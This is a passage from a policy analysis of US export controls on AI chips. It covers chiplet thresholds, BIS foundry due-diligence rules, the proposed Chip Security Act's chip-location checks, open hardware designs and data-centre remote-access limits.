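- Its density is 9,600 ÷ 1,600 mm² = 6.0.

The package is in the upper category on either test. The 2023 formula adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, and a package with several dies counts as one circuit. If BIS counted each die separately, a designer could get under any limit by splitting a chip into smaller dies and connecting them with UCIe.

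Selling the four chiplets separately would not help. Each has a TPP above 1,600 and the same density of 6.0, just enough for the upper category. BIS added the density test to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips that together would be just as powerful. If the start-up enlarged each chiplet by 6 mm², the density would fall to 5.91 and the chiplet would drop into the lower category. To leave that category too without losing speed, each chiplet would need more than 1,500 mm² of silicon, far too much for a single die.

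The start-up could avoid the thresholds more effectively by dividing the same silicon into eight chiplets of 150 TOPS and 200 mm². Each would have a TPP of 1,200, below every threshold, but a packaging firm could combine them into an accelerator with the original TPP of 9,600.

BIS dealt with this in January 2025. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it warned that a customer could order a modest die from a foundry and have another firm package it into something much more powerful. Foundries and packaging firms must therefore presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is in the upper category. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

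1. The designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging firm on BIS's approved list does the work and attests to the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS estimates the count by multiplying a die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit on each square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, each of the eight small dies would have 20 billion transistors, and the package would have 160 billion. A packaging firm could not truthfully attest that the package was under the limit, so the start-up would need approved or authorized status, or its foundry would need a licence.

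A buyer could still package the eight dies separately and put them on one circuit board. Each package would pass, but a UCIe link reaches less than 25 mm even on a standard package, so the dies would have to communicate over slower connections that use more power. The control therefore allows small chips but makes them less effective as a substitute for a large one.

The November 2026 amendment to the foundry rule closed the second and third routes to designers based in, or with owners in, China, Russia and other listed countries, as 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. BIS also closed them to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It wanted to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting designs into dies below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

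An honest start-up in Singapore now faces the same obstacle as a shell company. Small designers were the main users of the two closed routes, and approved status is hard to get quickly. BIS's first list of approved designers, in January 2025, had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and the AI chip company Cerebras, but none of the eight young companies compared earlier. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could use the "authorized" route if their foundry reported on them every quarter. Under the 2025 text, a company can use this route after 13 April 2026 only if it has applied for approval, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies.

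### Controls that need the designer's help

BIS can calculate TPP from a datasheet, but it cannot tell from a datasheet where a chip is or what its owner is doing with it. Some proposals would have the chip itself help to answer these questions. A location check could work like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and sends it back.
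3. The server checks the signature and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km.

An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The check is therefore good at confirming that a chip is near where it should be, but it cannot prove that a chip is in China.

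A usage limit would go further. For example, the chip might run at full speed only while it held a signed permit that the maker renewed every few months. A smuggled chip would slow down when its permit ran out.

Both controls need protected storage for the key, firmware that the owner cannot replace, and some resistance to physical tampering. An accelerator's control cores could run this firmware whether or not they use RISC-V, but each designer has to include and maintain the feature.

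The cost per chip would be higher for companies that sell fewer chips. If a secure block cost $5 million to design and test, a company that sold five million chips would pay $1 per chip, while a start-up that sold 20,000 would pay $250. The government would also have to check far more designs. One bad implementation could give smugglers a supply of untraceable chips, but only if the chips were good enough to be worth smuggling.

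### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such measures a condition of export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip had gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable with techniques available when the law took effect.

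The mechanism could be inspections of data centres, statements by companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so it does not have to be a circuit. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the text calls the inspections "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move smuggled chips elsewhere beforehand.

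Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could implement the measures. Nvidia did not confirm this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Even if Nvidia can comply, a company with 200 engineers might find it much harder.

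The one-year deadline would also be tight for new hardware. A company whose chip was nearly finished when the law took effect would have to rely on firmware, inspections or paperwork.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that by November a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill included chip security mechanisms. In early December, Congress had not finished the defence bill, and the requirement was not yet law.

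The quoted text attaches the duty to the exported product and leaves its designer's identity out of it. This makes the bill better suited to a world of many designers than it may first appear:

- If a start-up sells its own accelerator abroad, the chip needs a mechanism just as Nvidia's would.
- If Tenstorrent licenses a design to another company, the chip that company exports needs the mechanism. It would probably ask Tenstorrent to supply one.
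- If a company manufactures a chip from public code, such as the Esperanto designs that Ainekko published, the people who wrote the code export no product. The company that ships the chip has to add the mechanism.
- If a Chinese foundry makes the chip for a Chinese data centre, there may be no export for the law to regulate.

Public code removes one safeguard, because anyone who orders chips from an open design can delete a security block before manufacturing, whereas Nvidia's customers cannot take one out of a GPU. An exporter who did this would break the law, but the foundry might not notice. Congress could hardly solve this by requiring the block in the code itself, because the export rules don't cover published designs and people could share a version without it.

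### What rivals could check in an open design

Open designs might also make built-in controls more acceptable. A Chinese buyer has little reason to trust an American circuit that reports a chip's location if the circuit's design is secret, since it might do other things too. After the US government allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, the Chinese government told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks China more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for better chips. Still, such a complaint is hard to disprove when the design is closed.

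If the security block were open, engineers in both countries could read its code, simulate it and try to prove that it sends nothing except the signed reply. A location check relies on a secret key in each chip, so publishing the circuit need not weaken it. Outsiders, including smugglers, would also be more likely to find mistakes.

The industry already shares some security hardware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, an open block with a RISC-V core, so that data-centre chips can check their own firmware and prove to others what they are running. A start-up could add a similar block instead of designing its own, which would reduce the cost per chip. Such a project might lead to a common location check, but Caliptra alone does not provide one.

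Openness would also help foundries. In its 2025 rule, BIS noted that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design file, a restriction that would not apply to public code. BIS also found that performance is hard to judge from a design file, so its rule relies on transistor counts, which an open design does not make more accurate.

### What the code cannot show about the chip

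An inspector who approves the code still has to find out whether a particular chip matches it. Someone could have changed the design between the published code and the foundry's masks, for example by adding a second key. The chip will also contain parts that nobody published, such as its PHYs and the foundry's standard cells. The inspector also cannot learn from the code who holds the keys, what firmware the chip will load next year or how many chips the foundry made.

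A laboratory can check a chip by removing its layers one at a time, photographing them and comparing the images with the layout. This is slow on an advanced chip with tens of billions of transistors, and it destroys the chip. Some changes are hard to see, because altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors can disable a circuit without changing its shape.

If someone changed the masks, every chip made from them has the change, and a thorough examination of one could reveal it. A few altered chips among many are harder to find. If 1% of a large delivery is altered and the laboratory always recognises an altered chip, testing 100 chips at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance requires testing about 300. Because the examination destroys the chip, testing 300 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million in hardware.

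The two sides could lower that cost by watching the foundry make the masks, or by putting the security block on a small, separate chiplet made with an older process, which would make it easier to photograph. UCIe could connect such a chiplet to accelerators from many companies. But the accelerator would have to be designed not to run without the chiplet, and inspectors would also have to verify the part of the main die that enforces this.

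Open code therefore helps most when two rivals have already agreed to inspections and both want them to succeed. It would do much less to expose a government that controlled its own foundry and wanted to cheat.

### Designer, foundry or data centre

A government can apply controls to the designer, the foundry or the data centre. More designers would affect each differently.

| Where the control applies | What officials can check there | Effect of many more designers | Main way around it |
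|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Ownership, customers, built-in security | More companies to vet, and nobody to vet behind public code | Use another design, or remove the security block |
| Foundry | Process, die area, number of wafers, who is paying | More customers, but the same few foundries | Shell companies, or a Chinese foundry |
| Data centre | Total computing power and who rents it | Little, because the chips' TPP can be added up | Several smaller sites, or a data centre in China |

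BIS argued in 2025 that the few foundries able to make chips in the upper category can report on a much wider set of designers. If the number of accelerator designers grew from 20 to 200, BIS would have ten times as many companies to vet but would still get most of its information from TSMC and Samsung. However, a foundry can't track a chip after shipping it, and smuggling often happens later. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* presents location checks as a response to large-scale smuggling, which undermines the controls.

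Until November 2026, remote access to data centres was a large gap in the chip controls. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a Malaysian data centre.

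The November rule narrows this gap. A seller needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Overseas data centres that serve such companies must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

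The threshold of 12 million TPP is low for a large data centre. About 334 B200s, 750 Rebel-Quads or 2,260 Blackhole cards would exceed it, and the B200s would draw about a third of a megawatt. To calculate a data centre's total TPP, an official needs to know each chip's speed, but not who designed it or what instructions it runs.

A customer could try to stay below the limit at each operator by renting from several. The rule counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describe these as sites that share resources and balance work as a single unit. A customer's use across unrelated operators would be harder to add up, though splitting one training run between them would slow it down. The January 2026 rule, as published in the Federal Register, addresses a related problem by requiring buyers of licensed chips in China to screen their own remote users, but American officials would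 have trouble checking that they did.

As the number of designers grows, the foundry and the data centre become better places to apply controls than the designer. Built-in security could still help to find smuggled chips, but it would be risky to depend on every designer to include it. None of these controls would do much about chips that a Chinese foundry made from public code for a data centre in China. The limits on those chips would be China's own foundry capacity and its supply of HBM.
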